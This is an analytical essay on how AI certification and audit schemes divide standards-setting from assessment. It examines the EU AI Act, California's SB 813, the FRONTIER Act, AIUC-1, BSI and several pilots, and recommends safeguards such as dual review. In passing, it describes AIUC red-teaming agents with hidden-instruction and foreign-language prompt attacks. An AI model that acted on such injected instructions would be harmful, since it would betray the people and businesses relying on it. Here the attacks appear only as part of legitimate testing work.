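- The body, its top managers and its assessment staff may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or represent those who are. (The body may use a system that it needs for its own operations.)
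- They may not do other work that could conflict with their independent judgement, and the Act mentions consultancy in particular.
- The body must document and apply procedures that safeguard its impartiality.

The national authority that approves notified bodies must not carry out assessments itself or sell consultancy. The officials who decide on an approval must also be different from those who examined the applicant.

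Notified bodies can still help draft the standards. Article 31 requires them to take part in European standards organisations, directly or through a representative, or to stay up to date with the relevant standards. Their participation lets drafters learn from assessments, which is difficult in many separated designs. Assessors also bring their commercial interests to the committee, but they sit alongside other members, and the Commission decides whether to publish the reference to the standard.

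Under the Act, providers assess their own systems for most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring. The Act uses notified bodies mainly for biometric systems, and for products such as medical devices whose own laws already require an outside assessment. A company that makes software for screening job applicants would assess that software against a standard that others wrote. This separates standards-setting from assessment almost completely, but it leaves the assessment to the company with the most to gain from a pass.

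The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but the requirements those bodies would assess against will apply later than planned. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). One reason for the delay was that the harmonised standards were late.

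Late standards can also leave the assessor doing both jobs. A provider may assess its own biometric system internally only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. If neither exists, the provider must go to a notified body, which has to work out for itself how the Act's general requirements apply to that system.

### The four principles behind the IVO model

Kalkar and colleagues published their plan for independent verification organisations in November 2026. It divides the work among more bodies than the ISO/IEC or EU designs do, and rests on four principles:

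1. An IVO's findings are evidence and do not settle what happens next. Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide whether to allow, punish, insure or buy the system.
2. Those who set rules do not apply them, which keeps lawmakers and standards-setters out of the evaluations.
3. Those who apply rules do not police themselves. A separate body decides who qualifies as an IVO, reviews the quality of its work and can penalise it.
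4. Those who pay for evaluations do not control them, which in this plan means that companies pay into a pooled fund.

The second principle limits the IVO as well as the standards-setter. Kalkar and colleagues do not want an IVO to decide which risks deserve regulation, because its staff might favour the risks that matter most to their own school of thought. For example, an IVO that considered flattery more dangerous than fraud could report what it saw, but it couldn't add flattery to the criteria.

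In one proposed arrangement, an IVO with designated competence in both AI and education would test a tutoring program built on a large AI model against criteria set by others. Schools, teachers and parents would get the findings in suitable detail and make their own choices. A certification body, by contrast, both judges the evidence and decides whether a company may use the mark. Taking that decision away from the assessor makes a favourable report less valuable and presumably reduces the pressure to produce one, unless buyers treat every favourable report as a pass anyway.

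The body that designates IVOs must not carry out evaluations either. If it did, it would compete with the firms it supervises, and no higher body would review its evaluations.

Kalkar and colleagues do not follow their second principle everywhere. Although their plan is built on separation, it would let the organisations that certify individual evaluators both set the competency requirements and decide who meets them, provided that an independent body accredits these organisations. The boundary is a little unclear, because the plan also gives standards-setters a part in writing criteria for evaluator certification. Professional bodies commonly combine the two functions in this way, and it may be good enough for testing people.

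### Who sets the criteria under SB 813

California's SB 813 twice changed how far apart it placed the two functions before it became law. The first version in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have given both to the same private bodies, which could certify AI models and decertify any that failed the bodies' own requirements. Certification would also have given a model's developer a presumption of reasonable care if someone sued over an injury.

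A later version of the bill had a state commission develop standards for auditors. Amendments of 24 August 2026 removed the commission and the state-written standards, a change the Business Software Alliance welcomed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the amended bill on 9 September 2026, although some commentary says it failed. Some summaries still describe the commission as though the law had created it.

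Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, the state's Government Operations Agency sets criteria for IVOs but not for AI systems. Applicants submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods that they propose to use, and the statute defines an IVO partly by its expertise in identifying them. Where another California law already imposes a duty on a developer, an IVO can check whether the developer has the controls to comply. Elsewhere it largely chooses its own yardstick, subject to the agency's view of whether it deserves the designation. (In Connecticut's pilot, by contrast, IVOs assess systems against standards that the state sets.)

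The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to advise on the "identification of standards". Identification could matter a lot in court, because an audit that followed a standard "identified" under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

The Business Software Alliance objected that the bill doesn't specify who formally identifies a standard or by what process. Some of its members could face such lawsuits, but the enacted text supports its objection. The agency must "identify and consider" existing standards when deciding who may be an IVO, but a standard for judging auditors isn't necessarily a standard for judging AI systems.

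The agency has an early chance to narrow the gap when it writes the IVO criteria. According to Mondaq, an executive order of 18 September moved its deadline for publishing them from the start of 2028 to 1 May 2027. The agency could require each IVO to name the outside standard behind every pass mark and to disclose where no such standard exists.

### Who would set the criteria under the FRONTIER Act

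The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, would give the federal government a larger role. It would make the very largest AI developers hire a licensed IVO, which would report at least every six months. Several parties would share the writing of the criteria:

- Congress would set the overall test, which is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.
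- An Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and for the assessments, and would license the IVOs.
- Each developer would write its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous.
- Each IVO would propose the benchmarks and methods for judging whether all this was adequate. The Under Secretary would have to approve every element of its plan before granting a licence.

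Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, praises the bill for setting one public standard while letting competing IVOs improve their methods. But that standard leaves much to the assessor's judgement. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. Under the same statutory test, an IVO that values the model's benefits at $50 billion would find the risk acceptable, while one that values them at $5 billion would not. Unless the Under Secretary's rules specify how to count benefits, the IVO's plan will in effect set the pass mark.

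The bill gives IVOs a strong reason to be careful, because the Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified fell short. An IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes, and that the developer's failure to make them was to blame. This could encourage IVOs to recommend fixes freely, which they would then judge in their next report. Kalkar and colleagues would have the IVO describe the problem and the evidence needed to show that the developer has solved it. The developer would design the solution, so the IVO would not later assess its own recommendation.

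According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary, not the IVO, could then suspend or restrict the model, which fits the principle that findings are evidence. However, the Under Secretary would both write the minimum requirements for assessments and decide which IVOs meet them. Kalkar and colleagues would give these two jobs to different bodies.

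The bill is not law, and Trahan has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the new version as the least prescriptive of three serious frontier AI bills. It adds that none of the three overrides stronger state laws, whereas the July text would have stopped states from adding their own rules on independent verification of catastrophic risk. Another of the three, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

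### A procedure for choosing

A scheme should decide how far apart to place standards-setting and assessment based mostly on the consequences of a wrongly granted certificate, how many assessors exist, and how settled the criteria are. No study has established the cut-offs, so the numbers here are rough.

1. Start with the harm from a wrong pass, and check whether a certificate brings any legal benefit. If a mistake could kill people, cost them jobs or help a company in court, a public authority should set or approve the pass mark. For refunds above a shop's limit, a private standards-setter is enough.
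2. Count the assessors that can do the work and have no tie to the standards-setter. With none or one, there is hardly anyone to license, so use internal barriers and have outsiders approve the criteria. With two to four, license them and back-check their work. With five or more, an accreditation body starts to be worth its cost.
3. Give two teams the same systems and only the published criteria. If they disagree on more than about one case in ten, moving the drafters further away will probably make the grades less consistent. Keep drafters and assessors in close written contact, and publish findings instead of certificates until the teams agree more often.

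The third step need not delay a whole scheme. Kalkar and colleagues suggest separating criteria that assessors can already verify from those that still lack a reliable method of measurement. For example, Larkfield's scheme could certify compliance with the refund limit now and report findings, without certifying them, on whether the agent manipulates customers.

A new scheme for refund agents might have low stakes, two outside assessors and one fairly settled criterion, in which case licensing would suit it. If the same standards-setter moved into software that screens job applicants, the assessors might be the same but the stakes would be much higher, so the standards-setter should seek public approval of the pass mark before issuing anything.

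The answers conflict for the most capable AI systems, where the stakes are very high, assessors are few and the criteria are immature. Waiting for mature criteria would leave these systems unchecked, while a private body that both set the standards and did the assessments would have too much power over the result. A reasonable compromise is for a public authority to set the required outcome, including how to weigh benefits against risks, and to approve each assessor's methods before use. Assessors would send their findings to a regulator, and nobody would sell a pass. The July FRONTIER Act came fairly close to this, but it gave too little guidance on how to weigh benefits against risks.

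A scheme that starts with one body both setting standards and assessing against them should specify at the outset what will require that body to give up one role, such as the arrival of a third qualified outside assessor or the issue of the hundredth certificate. Otherwise the body will choose the timing itself, and the income from the role it would give up will be a reason to delay.

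## How the first AI schemes and pilots divided the work

Several of the earliest AI schemes began with one body both setting the standards and assessing against them, and none of these schemes appears to have published a date or condition for giving up either role. Other schemes separated the roles from the start, at least on paper.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, offers a certificate for AI agents called AIUC-1 and also earns money from insuring the agents. The Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit, tried out its own scheme on a bank's software in Canada in 2023. SAIG, a Dutch foundation, certifies people's knowledge of AI rather than AI systems. ForHumanity, another non-profit, writes criteria for other organisations to audit against. BSI sells several AI assessments, one of which is still a pilot. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot in which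 the state writes the criteria.

| Scheme | Writes the criteria | Gathers evidence | Tests | Decides | Hears appeals | Who earns what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, with outside advice | An AIUC-approved auditor that the client picks | AIUC | AIUC | Not stated | The client pays the auditor; AIUC also earns from insurance |
| Canadian pilot, 2023 | Responsible AI Institute | The institute | The institute, with some help from Fairly AI | The institute | Not stated | Fees not stated; the client was a member of the institute |
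| ForHumanity | ForHumanity, ideally with a regulator's approval | A licensed certification body | The certification body | The certification body | Under a process in the audit manual | ForHumanity charges to certify auditors; audit fees not stated |
| BSI biometric pilot | EU law | BSI | BSI | BSI, without legal effect so far | Not stated | BSI sells the service |
| SAIG | SAIG's board | An outside contractor | The contractor | SAIG's board | A board member who took no part in the decision | The board sets the fees |
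| Connecticut pilot | The state | IVOs | IVOs | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

"Not stated" means that the public descriptions don't cover the point, though a contract or the law may. Early schemes describe appeals less than any other job. The public descriptions don't explain how a company could challenge AIUC's refusal to certify it. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide from a firm that sells AI security testing, notes that AIUC also publishes no procedure or grace period for a client that fails a retest.

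### How an agent gets an AIUC-1 certificate

Suppose Larkfield wants an AIUC-1 certificate for its refund agent. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the scheme has more than 50 controls but no definition of "AI agent", so the client decides which agent, tools and data flows to submit. Larkfield could submit a version that only looks up orders and leave out the tool that pays refunds.

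Larkfield then hires one of the auditors AIUC has approved. Schellman (2026), an American compliance firm, became the first in February 2026. Schellman collects the evidence, writes a detailed report and offers "certification guidance", while AIUC does the technical testing and issues the certificate. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that gained full approval in November, describes the same division, in which the auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of hostile prompts. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, and the certificate lasts a year.

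Mindgard says the auditor does the testing, but the auditors say AIUC does it. Mindgard also gives the size of the test library, which has more than 5,000 scenarios. Many are variants of the same attack, such as an instruction hidden in a web page or written in another language. Larkfield can therefore learn little from the total about how hard anyone will try to get a forbidden refund paid in two halves.

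Two organisations examine every agent, but they examine different things. AIUC presumably reads the auditor's report before it issues a certificate, so the documentary evidence gets a second review. But nobody outside AIUC is responsible for checking AIUC's own tests, the part of the scheme that its supporters value most.

AIUC-1 auditors are also poorly placed to dispute AIUC's test results. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier answers to an accreditation body that takes no part in the client's assessment, whereas an AIUC-1 auditor answers to AIUC. Sensiba received provisional approval in the summer of 2026 and then carried out a "witness audit" of Cresta, a customer-service platform, while AIUC watched. This is a sensible way to check an auditor's competence, but it also means that an auditor who doubted AIUC's results would be challenging the company that approved it.

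Advice and assessment overlap too. Sensiba recommends that clients start with a gap assessment, which compares their current controls and practices with the criteria, and invites them to speak to its own staff. An article published by both Schellman and the Cloud Security Alliance describes AIUC's team doing the gap assessment and helping the client fix problems before certification. An assessor can tell Larkfield that its refund limit fails as part of ordinary assessment, but helping to redesign the limit and then testing it would conflict with the ban on consultancy in ISO/IEC 17065. No accreditation body enforces that ban on AIUC-1, which rests on AIUC's own authority.

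AIUC takes outside advice on the criteria. Schellman reported in February 2026 that the consortium behind the scheme had more than 60 security leaders, and Sensiba later reported more than 250. Many of them work for companies that buy AI agents and so have good reason to want strict criteria. Companies that sell agents also contribute. Mindgard lists the voice-software company ElevenLabs among the firms that gave technical input, and ElevenLabs was also the first company to earn the certificate and the first to buy the insurance. AIUC publishes the final text, and it can overrule advisers more easily than it could overrule voting members.

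### Do insured losses keep the certifier strict?

Zeltser's main concern is what he calls the incentive chain. AIUC writes the criteria, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. He credits the security researcher Zack Korman with the argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. AIUC can't easily dismiss the comparison. It modelled its standard on Moody's ratings and on SOC 2, a long-established report on a company's information controls, according to TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, in *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

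The founders reply that a lax certificate would cost them money, because AIUC would bear losses on certified agents. When the company launched, Kvist told Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". An agent that passed could get better insurance terms, as a car with airbags does. Kvist also pointed out that independent bodies crash-test Toyota's cars, rather than Toyota itself. There are good precedents for insurers in this role. The American product-testing organisation UL grew out of the insurance industry, and car insurers built crash-test standards.

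Those car insurers pay claims with their own money. It is less clear whether AIUC does. Zeltser writes that it sells insurance, while The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) reported that it works with some of the largest insurers to provide policies. Mindgard gives the most detail, relying on media reports. It says AIUC is not a licensed insurer, but designs the policies, prices the risk, commits a licensed partner to the cover and keeps a commission. The commission may include a part that grows when claims are low. The partner issues the policy and pays the claims, and Mindgard names Beazley as one partner.

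These accounts are consistent, because a company can sell a policy without bearing its losses. AIUC does not appear to have published its commission rate or confirmed that any of the commission depends on claims, which matters a great deal for the founders' reply.

Northgate's looser threshold brought in 20 extra clients and $600,000 a year. If ten of those clients also buy insurance at $50,000 each, and their agents cause $1 million in claims, Northgate's gain depends on how it earns money from the policies. The commission rates are invented too.

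| How Northgate earns from the policies | Gain before claims | Gain after $1 million in claims | Claims that would wipe out the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the insurer, keeps the premiums and pays the claims | $1,100,000 | $100,000 | $1.1 million |
| It takes 15% of premiums | $675,000 | $675,000 | No amount, directly |
| It takes 15% of premiums and 10% of the insurer's profit | $717,500 | $617,500 | About $7.2 million |

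In the last row, Northgate takes $75,000 in commission, which leaves the insurer $425,000 before claims. Northgate's tenth of that is $42,500. Each further dollar of claims costs Northgate ten cents, and only if the insurer's other policies earn enough profit for Northgate's share to keep falling.

The founders' reply would be strong if AIUC carried the losses, but it is much weaker if AIUC earns commission. Still, an insurer that kept paying for AIUC's mistakes would stop backing its policies, which would hurt AIUC far more than a smaller commission. Kvist predicted in 2025 that insurance for AI agents would be a $500 billion market by 2030. If AIUC's founders believe anything close to that, they should be willing to refuse some certificates now to protect the larger business later.

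But the insurance only disciplines AIUC over harms that turn into claims. A certified client may not buy a policy. According to TBPN Digest, the ElevenLabs policy covers financial loss from false statements by the agent and leaks of data. AIUC-1 also has a domain for effects on society, including biased decisions, and somebody who never learns that an agent treated them unfairly will not file a claim. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls in the safety and society domains, so the insurance may be weakest where the testing is weakest too. (Compulsory insurance would bring in the clients who don't buy a policy, though not the victims who never claim.)

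AIUC could settle much of this by publishing how much of its insurance income depends on claims, what share of certified clients buy a policy, and how claims on certified agents compare with claims on others. Until then, I would treat the reply as a reason to expect some restraint, but not as a substitute for an outside check.

### The partnership with the AICPA

In October 2026, AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, to offer a review of the business risks of AI systems and agents, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes the offering as a SOC 2 examination paired with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly retests.

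The two halves of this package divide the work differently. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) explains that the AICPA writes the criteria for SOC 2 and licensed independent accountants assess companies against them. When the AICPA wanted to change the criteria that month, it opened a public consultation. A client of the joint offering would therefore get a SOC 2 report from an accountant who doesn't set the criteria, and a certificate from AIUC, which sets the standard and also assesses against it. AIUC keeps control of its tests and certificate under the pairing, though a shop that sees the AICPA's name might easily assume otherwise.

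SOC 2 does not prove that separation is enough, either. Zeltser notes that SOC 2 auditors compete for repeat business and that promises of a "fast and easy" report have damaged its credibility. AIUC-1 also lets clients choose their auditors, so it shares this weakness in addition to its own.

Desai calls the offering promising but wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start work and to undergo independent quality review. Desai heads Schellman and so has a stake in the market for such assessments, but the proposal is still worth applying to AIUC-1. Under that scheme, AIUC judges the quality of the auditors whose reports it relies on to issue certificates, and no equivalent body judges AIUC.

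Clients and assessors are also starting to overlap. Fieldguide, whose AI agents help accounting firms carry out audits, announced in May 2026 that it had earned AIUC-1 certification after an assessment by Schellman (Fieldguide, 2026). If an auditor used Fieldguide's agents on an AIUC-1 job, it would be assessing one client with software from another. That may well be harmless, but the scheme should require the auditor to disclose it.

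### The Canadian pilot

In 2022, *RAI Institute Launches First-of-Its-Kind AI Certification Pilot with Standards Council of Canada* described a plan in which the Responsible AI Institute would write the assessment and an accredited outside auditor would carry it out and give the client the result. In the pilot, however, the institute did most of the work itself.

The 2023 pilot went differently, according to the Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI*. The Standards Council of Canada was trying out ISO/IEC 42001 and wanted to see how a scheme for individual systems might connect to it. The client was ATB Financial, a bank in Alberta with nearly 800,000 customers. It submitted software that suggests to its staff what to talk about next with a customer. The institute worked in three steps:

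1. It adapted its criteria to this use, starting from documents that ATB provided and checking its choices with experts.
2. It sent ATB the resulting questions, reviewed the answers and asked for more documents where it needed them. A company called Fairly AI helped test the controls that required extra expertise.
3. After a final date for documents, its own team scored the answers.

The software received a provisional certificate. The institute described no second reviewer, committee or appeal, and it did not explain what had happened to the outside auditor. Suitable auditors were hard to find in 2023, so perhaps none was available.

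The first step worries me more than the lack of an auditor. An assessor has to adapt general criteria to a particular use, because questions that suit hiring software make little sense for a bank's sales prompts. But here the people choosing the questions had already seen the client's documents. They could have finalized the questions from a description of the use before reading those documents.

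The institute also had several reasons to hope for a pass. ATB was a member, and the institute had helped it build its responsible AI practice. One of the institute's two stated aims was to validate its scheme, and it chose ATB as an ideal candidate because the bank was well prepared. The certificate may still have been deserved. But while a single well-prepared client could show that the procedure was workable, it could not show whether the institute would fail anyone.

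The scoring also left room for judgement. The Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Program Scheme Document (Sample)* (2022), a draft from the year before the pilot, has 89 scored questions in six areas. A system needs at least half the available points in every area. A total of 50 per cent then earns a plain certificate, 60 per cent silver, 70 per cent gold and 80 per cent platinum. On a five-point question, a "satisfactory" answer is worth one point and a "good" answer three. If every question carried five points, a system with satisfactory answers throughout would score 20 per cent and fail, while one with good answers throughout would score 60 per cent and earn silver. The body that decides what counts as "good" therefore largely determines the result.

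Clients could also write their own answers instead of choosing from the set ones, and the auditor would score these by "best judgment". The draft would have given an independent auditor a fair amount of discretion, but in the pilot the people who wrote the questions had that discretion.

The Standards Council accredits certification bodies in Canada, so its association with the pilot could lead readers to assume a stronger outside check than the published steps show. The institute reported that the Council learned from the exercise and presented it at international events. The institute did not publish a score for ATB's software or a repeat of the assessment by anyone else.

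### Criteria for others to use

ForHumanity comes closest to the arrangement that the Canadian pilot had planned. Under its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023), ForHumanity writes the criteria, drawing on more than 1,500 contributors, and seeks a regulator's approval where it can. For its scheme on British data protection law, that regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office. Licensed certification bodies carry out the audits and decide at their sole discretion who complies. They also need accreditation where the country requires it.

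The manual's rules on advice are unusually strict. A firm may prepare a client for an audit or conduct the audit, but not both. An auditor may not coach the client during the audit, and is liable if it falsely states that the client complies. AIUC-1's auditors would find these terms much more burdensome than their present ones.

ForHumanity tries to limit interpretation by writing criteria that have only two outcomes, compliant or non-compliant. Some judgment remains, because a client can meet a "should" criterion either by following it or by documenting why it accepted the risk of not doing so. An auditor who didn't write the criterion decides whether that explanation is good enough, and can report difficulties with the criterion to ForHumanity as a request for a change.

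ForHumanity has some conflicts of interest of its own. It trains individual auditors, examines them and charges for their certificates, so it both sets the standard for auditors and assesses them against it, though it expects the accreditation service to review that work. It also licenses both auditors and consultants while policing collusion between them. And it often requires a client to hold several of its certificates at once. Under its British data protection scheme, for example, a supplier that handles personal data for the client must have its own certificate under a ForHumanity scheme. There is a decent legal reason for this, since a system that breaks privacy law shouldn't get a clean certificate under another law. But each such rule increases demand for ForHumanity's criteria and for auditors trained in them.

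The ethics committee and algorithm risk committee in the manual belong to the client and manage the client's risks. They don't oversee ForHumanity or the certification body, so neither serves as an impartiality committee.

Members of the Appia Foundation, a newer group, write its specifications in working groups open to all of them, according to Nemko Digital, a founding member that is part of a certification company. The members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with industrial companies, certifiers and insurers. No single assessor controls the text, which is an improvement on Northgate. But certifiers are writing the criteria alongside the future clients whose business they will seek, and none of the founders that Nemko Digital lists is a consumer group. Appia will need a voting rule under which the companies with the most to gain from easy criteria cannot outvote everyone else.

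### BSI as standards body and assessor

BSI announced three AI assessments on 14 October 2026, and its double role as standards-setter and assessor matters to a different degree in each. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes what they cover.

One BSI scheme is a pilot for high-risk biometric systems, such as those that recognise people at a distance or infer their emotions. It follows the procedure in the EU's AI Act, so BSI did not write the basic requirements. BSI is seeking designation as a notified body, and until it succeeds, the assessment only helps a client prepare. It has given no end date for the pilot. The risk of a conflict of interest will arise when a client from the pilot returns for the real assessment. If BSI has only told the client which documents fell short, it can probably assess them again without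 a conflict. If its staff explained how to fix the documents, they would be close to providing the consultancy that the Act forbids notified bodies to offer. BSI should decide now what its pilot staff may say, and keep a record of it.

Another BSI assessment measures how well a finished chatbot or summarising tool performs, for instance how often its answers are correct. BSI reports the results, strengths and areas for improvement to the client. The buyer decides whether 92 per cent correct is good enough, so BSI makes fewer judgements that it could skew.

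BSI's double role matters most in the remaining assessment, which covers how a company manages the risks of a particular AI product and leads to a certificate and the BSI Mark of Trust. The assessment is based on a framework from the American standards agency NIST and on ISO/IEC 23894. Both are guidance and contain no pass mark, so BSI sets the pass mark for an assessment it also runs. A buyer should ask for the document that sets it, and who outside the assessment business approved that document.

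BSI uses its standards work to promote its certification business. Its managing director for AI introduced the new services with the words "Having led the way in the development of AI standards". BSI publishes the British edition of ISO/IEC 42006 and is also one of the certification bodies the standard covers, with accreditation from three countries. An international committee wrote the text, which limits how far BSI could shape it to its own advantage. In National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst ‘wild west’ of unchecked providers*, BSI warned that AI developers supply many of Britain's AI assurance services and that this raises doubts about independence. That concern is reasonable, and it is fair to raise it about a standards body that sells certificates too.

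BSI's role in AIUC-1 is much simpler. Through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, it acts only as one of the scheme's outside auditors, auditing a client's policies and operational controls against criteria that AIUC wrote.

### SAIG and Connecticut

Under SAIG's *Board and governance*, outside contractors develop and deliver the assessments, work that most combined bodies keep in-house. A board of at least three people does nearly everything else, including adopting the scheme, deciding on certificates, handling objections and setting the fees. The contractors have no seat on the board, but they work for it and depend on it for the contract.

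An objection goes to a board member who took no part in the original decision, which is a stronger safeguard than most of the other schemes have published. The board has only three members, so one has to stay out of each certificate decision to be available to hear an objection. That member would also be judging two colleagues under a scheme that all three adopted. As of mid-2026, SAIG had not published the members' names.

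SAIG certifies that individuals understand AI well enough to meet its four-level standard. It doesn't certify AI systems, so the stakes are modest. SAIG's *For training partners* says that approved partners teach the courses, which keeps the people who earn money from training out of decisions about exam results. SAIG says it claims no formal accreditation, so it lacks the outside check that Kalkar and colleagues would require of a body that both sets standards and assesses against them.

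By contrast, Connecticut's HB 5222, which passed in May 2026, lets the state choose up to five expert-led IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets, Kalkar and colleagues report. No IVO can loosen those standards to win a client. The state both sets the standards and chooses the assessors, but it doesn't sell the assessments.

The limit of five would make back-checks fairly easy to organise. Connecticut could send the same hiring system to two IVOs without telling either about the other, and publish how often such pairs disagree. The law passed only this year, and the state has not yet published any results. Virginia decided in April 2026 to have a state commission study whether IVOs would be feasible and useful.

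### What a pilot should fix in advance

No AI pilot appears to have published a rule for dual review, in which a second person or team must examine every assessment before it counts, or for an impartiality committee with an external majority. There are therefore no case numbers, durations or error rates for either safeguard in AI. Fairly AI helped in Canada only with the controls that needed extra expertise, and SAIG's uninvolved board member sees only contested decisions.

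A pilot could start to fill this gap cheaply if its organisers made a few decisions before the first client applied. They should set the criteria before anyone opens a client's file, which the Canadian pilot did not do. They should also include systems that ought to fail. Suppose Northgate ran a pilot with ten refund agents and an outsider secretly planted a serious fault in two of them. If both passed, everyone would learn that the assessment could miss serious faults, which ten well-prepared volunteers could not have shown. The organisers should also promise to publish every result, including refusals and cases where a second reviewer disagreed, with clients' names removed if necessary.

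BSI's biometric pilot will presumably end when BSI becomes a notified body, but a pilot also needs a fixed end date in case that condition is never met. Eighteen months seems reasonable for an agent that changes every few weeks. The date should also apply to the certificates. If Northgate's pilot ended in June 2028, a one-year certificate issued that May would have eleven months left, and somebody would have to keep testing the agent or withdraw the certificate early. Any extension should need the consent of someone who earns nothing from it.

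A body that both sets a standard and assesses against it should split the two functions once enough other firms can do the particular job it would give up. The total number of assessors can mislead, because at least seven firms, including BSI, now offer audits against AIUC-1, yet AIUC still does all the technical testing. Schellman already sells AI red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), so there are plausible candidates for the tests. An outside firm could repeat AIUC's tests on five agents. If it reached the same results on all of them, a shortage of capable firms would no longer be a strong reason for AIUC to keep the testing.

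Someone outside the combined body has to decide when the condition is met. AIUC approves its own auditors, so it could otherwise delay a split by approving new ones slowly. The rule also needs a default, such as a halt to new certificates if the split hasn't happened within six months.

AIUC could keep the tests and hand the certification decision to an outside body that reads both the auditor's report and AIUC's test results. That may be enough, because it would give the tests the second review they now lack, with far less disruption than moving them. AIUC also has a reasonable interest in keeping its attack scenarios secret, and sharing them with seven firms would make leaks more likely.

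The Canadian institute called its certificate provisional. This showed readers that the scheme was immature, but not that one organisation had done nearly all the work. Most buyers will never read a governance page, so schemes should disclose this on the certificate itself. Northgate's certificate could carry this notice: "Northgate wrote the criteria, tested this agent and issued this certificate. It earns commission on insurance sold to certified companies. It will stop issuing certificates under this arrangement on 30 June 2028."

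A certificate issued in a pilot scheme also needs a name that nobody could mistake for that of a legal certificate. The AI Act's procedure for biometric systems leads to a Union technical documentation assessment certificate. Clients in BSI's pilot will want something to show their customers before BSI has the power to issue that certificate. A document titled "readiness report", with the date and system version on the front page, would be much harder to misuse.

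## Having two people or teams review each assessment

Dual review can be sequential or parallel. In sequential review, an assessor finishes the work and somebody else checks the file before the certification body decides. In parallel review, two assessors grade the same evidence without seeing each other's grades.

### Checking a finished file

The standards require only sequential review. Clause 7.5.1 of ISO/IEC 17065 requires at least one person who took no part in the evaluation to review all its information and results. Clause 7.6.2, reproduced in European Accreditation's *Question 42.3 Participation of clients in the committees in charge of decision* (2021), also bars anyone who took part in the evaluation from making the certification decision. One person may both review and decide, so a certificate needs at least two people.

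According to ANAB's *Product Certification Accreditation Program*, the reviewer has to verify that the evaluation was suitable, adequate and effective, which nobody can do from a summary or an existing certificate. For Larkfield's agent, the reviewer needs the conversation logs as well as the result "refund limit: pass".

ANAB applies the ban on reviewing your own work to each application separately, so two colleagues could spend the whole year reviewing each other's files, and each would have a reason to go easy on the other. Choosing reviewers at random would be an easy precaution. According to European Accreditation, a supervisor who observes an audit may not review it if they advised the audit team.

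The rules for management systems are looser in one important respect. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from an Indian accreditation body, sets out the clauses of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and the additions in ISO/IEC 42006. Clause 9.5.1.1 bars auditors from deciding whether to grant, renew or withdraw a certificate, and clause 9.5.2 requires an effective review before that decision. ISO/IEC 42006 adds that reviewers and decision-makers must know about AI and the technical aspects of what the auditors examined.

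Under clause 9.6.1, however, a certification body can keep a certificate in force after a surveillance visit based on the audit leader's conclusion alone. The body must have other staff monitor its surveillance work, and the leader must report any major problem so that someone else can review it. But if the auditor overlooks a serious problem, a second person might not examine the case. For an agent that changes every few weeks, a scheme should also send some clean surveillance reports, perhaps one in five, to a reviewer.

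Sequential review also has a weakness that the scheme's rules cannot remove. The reviewer knows the first assessor's grade before reading the evidence, and agreeing with it takes much less effort than building a case against a colleague.

### Grading the same evidence twice

Parallel review avoids this by hiding the grade. A workable procedure for Larkfield's agent might run as follows:

1. Someone who doesn't handle Larkfield's account draws two qualified assessors at random and checks that neither has a tie to the company. The pairs change from client to client.
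2. Both assessors get the same frozen file, with the dated criteria, design documents, test results and logs. It contains no notes or provisional grades from anyone else.
3. Each assessor grades every criterion, gives a reason and points to the evidence. The system locks these grades before the two may talk.
4. They discuss only the criteria on which they differ. An assessor can change a grade, but has to write down what prompted the change. If they still disagree, a third assessor decides without knowing who gave which grade. If the wording is to blame, the question goes to the standards-setter, which publishes its answer.
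5. The certification body keeps both original sets of grades beside the final one. Otherwise nobody can calculate how often assessors disagree, or notice that one of them always gives way.

A second review repeats the grading but not the testing. If a $20,000 assessment includes $5,000 for grading, a second set of grades adds 25% to the cost. But two assessors who receive the same bad evidence will probably reach the same bad conclusion. If the laboratory tested the agent only on 200 polite customers, for example, neither assessor will see how it handles rude ones. Each assessor should therefore be able to order extra tests before locking any grades.

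### How many more faults two reviewers catch

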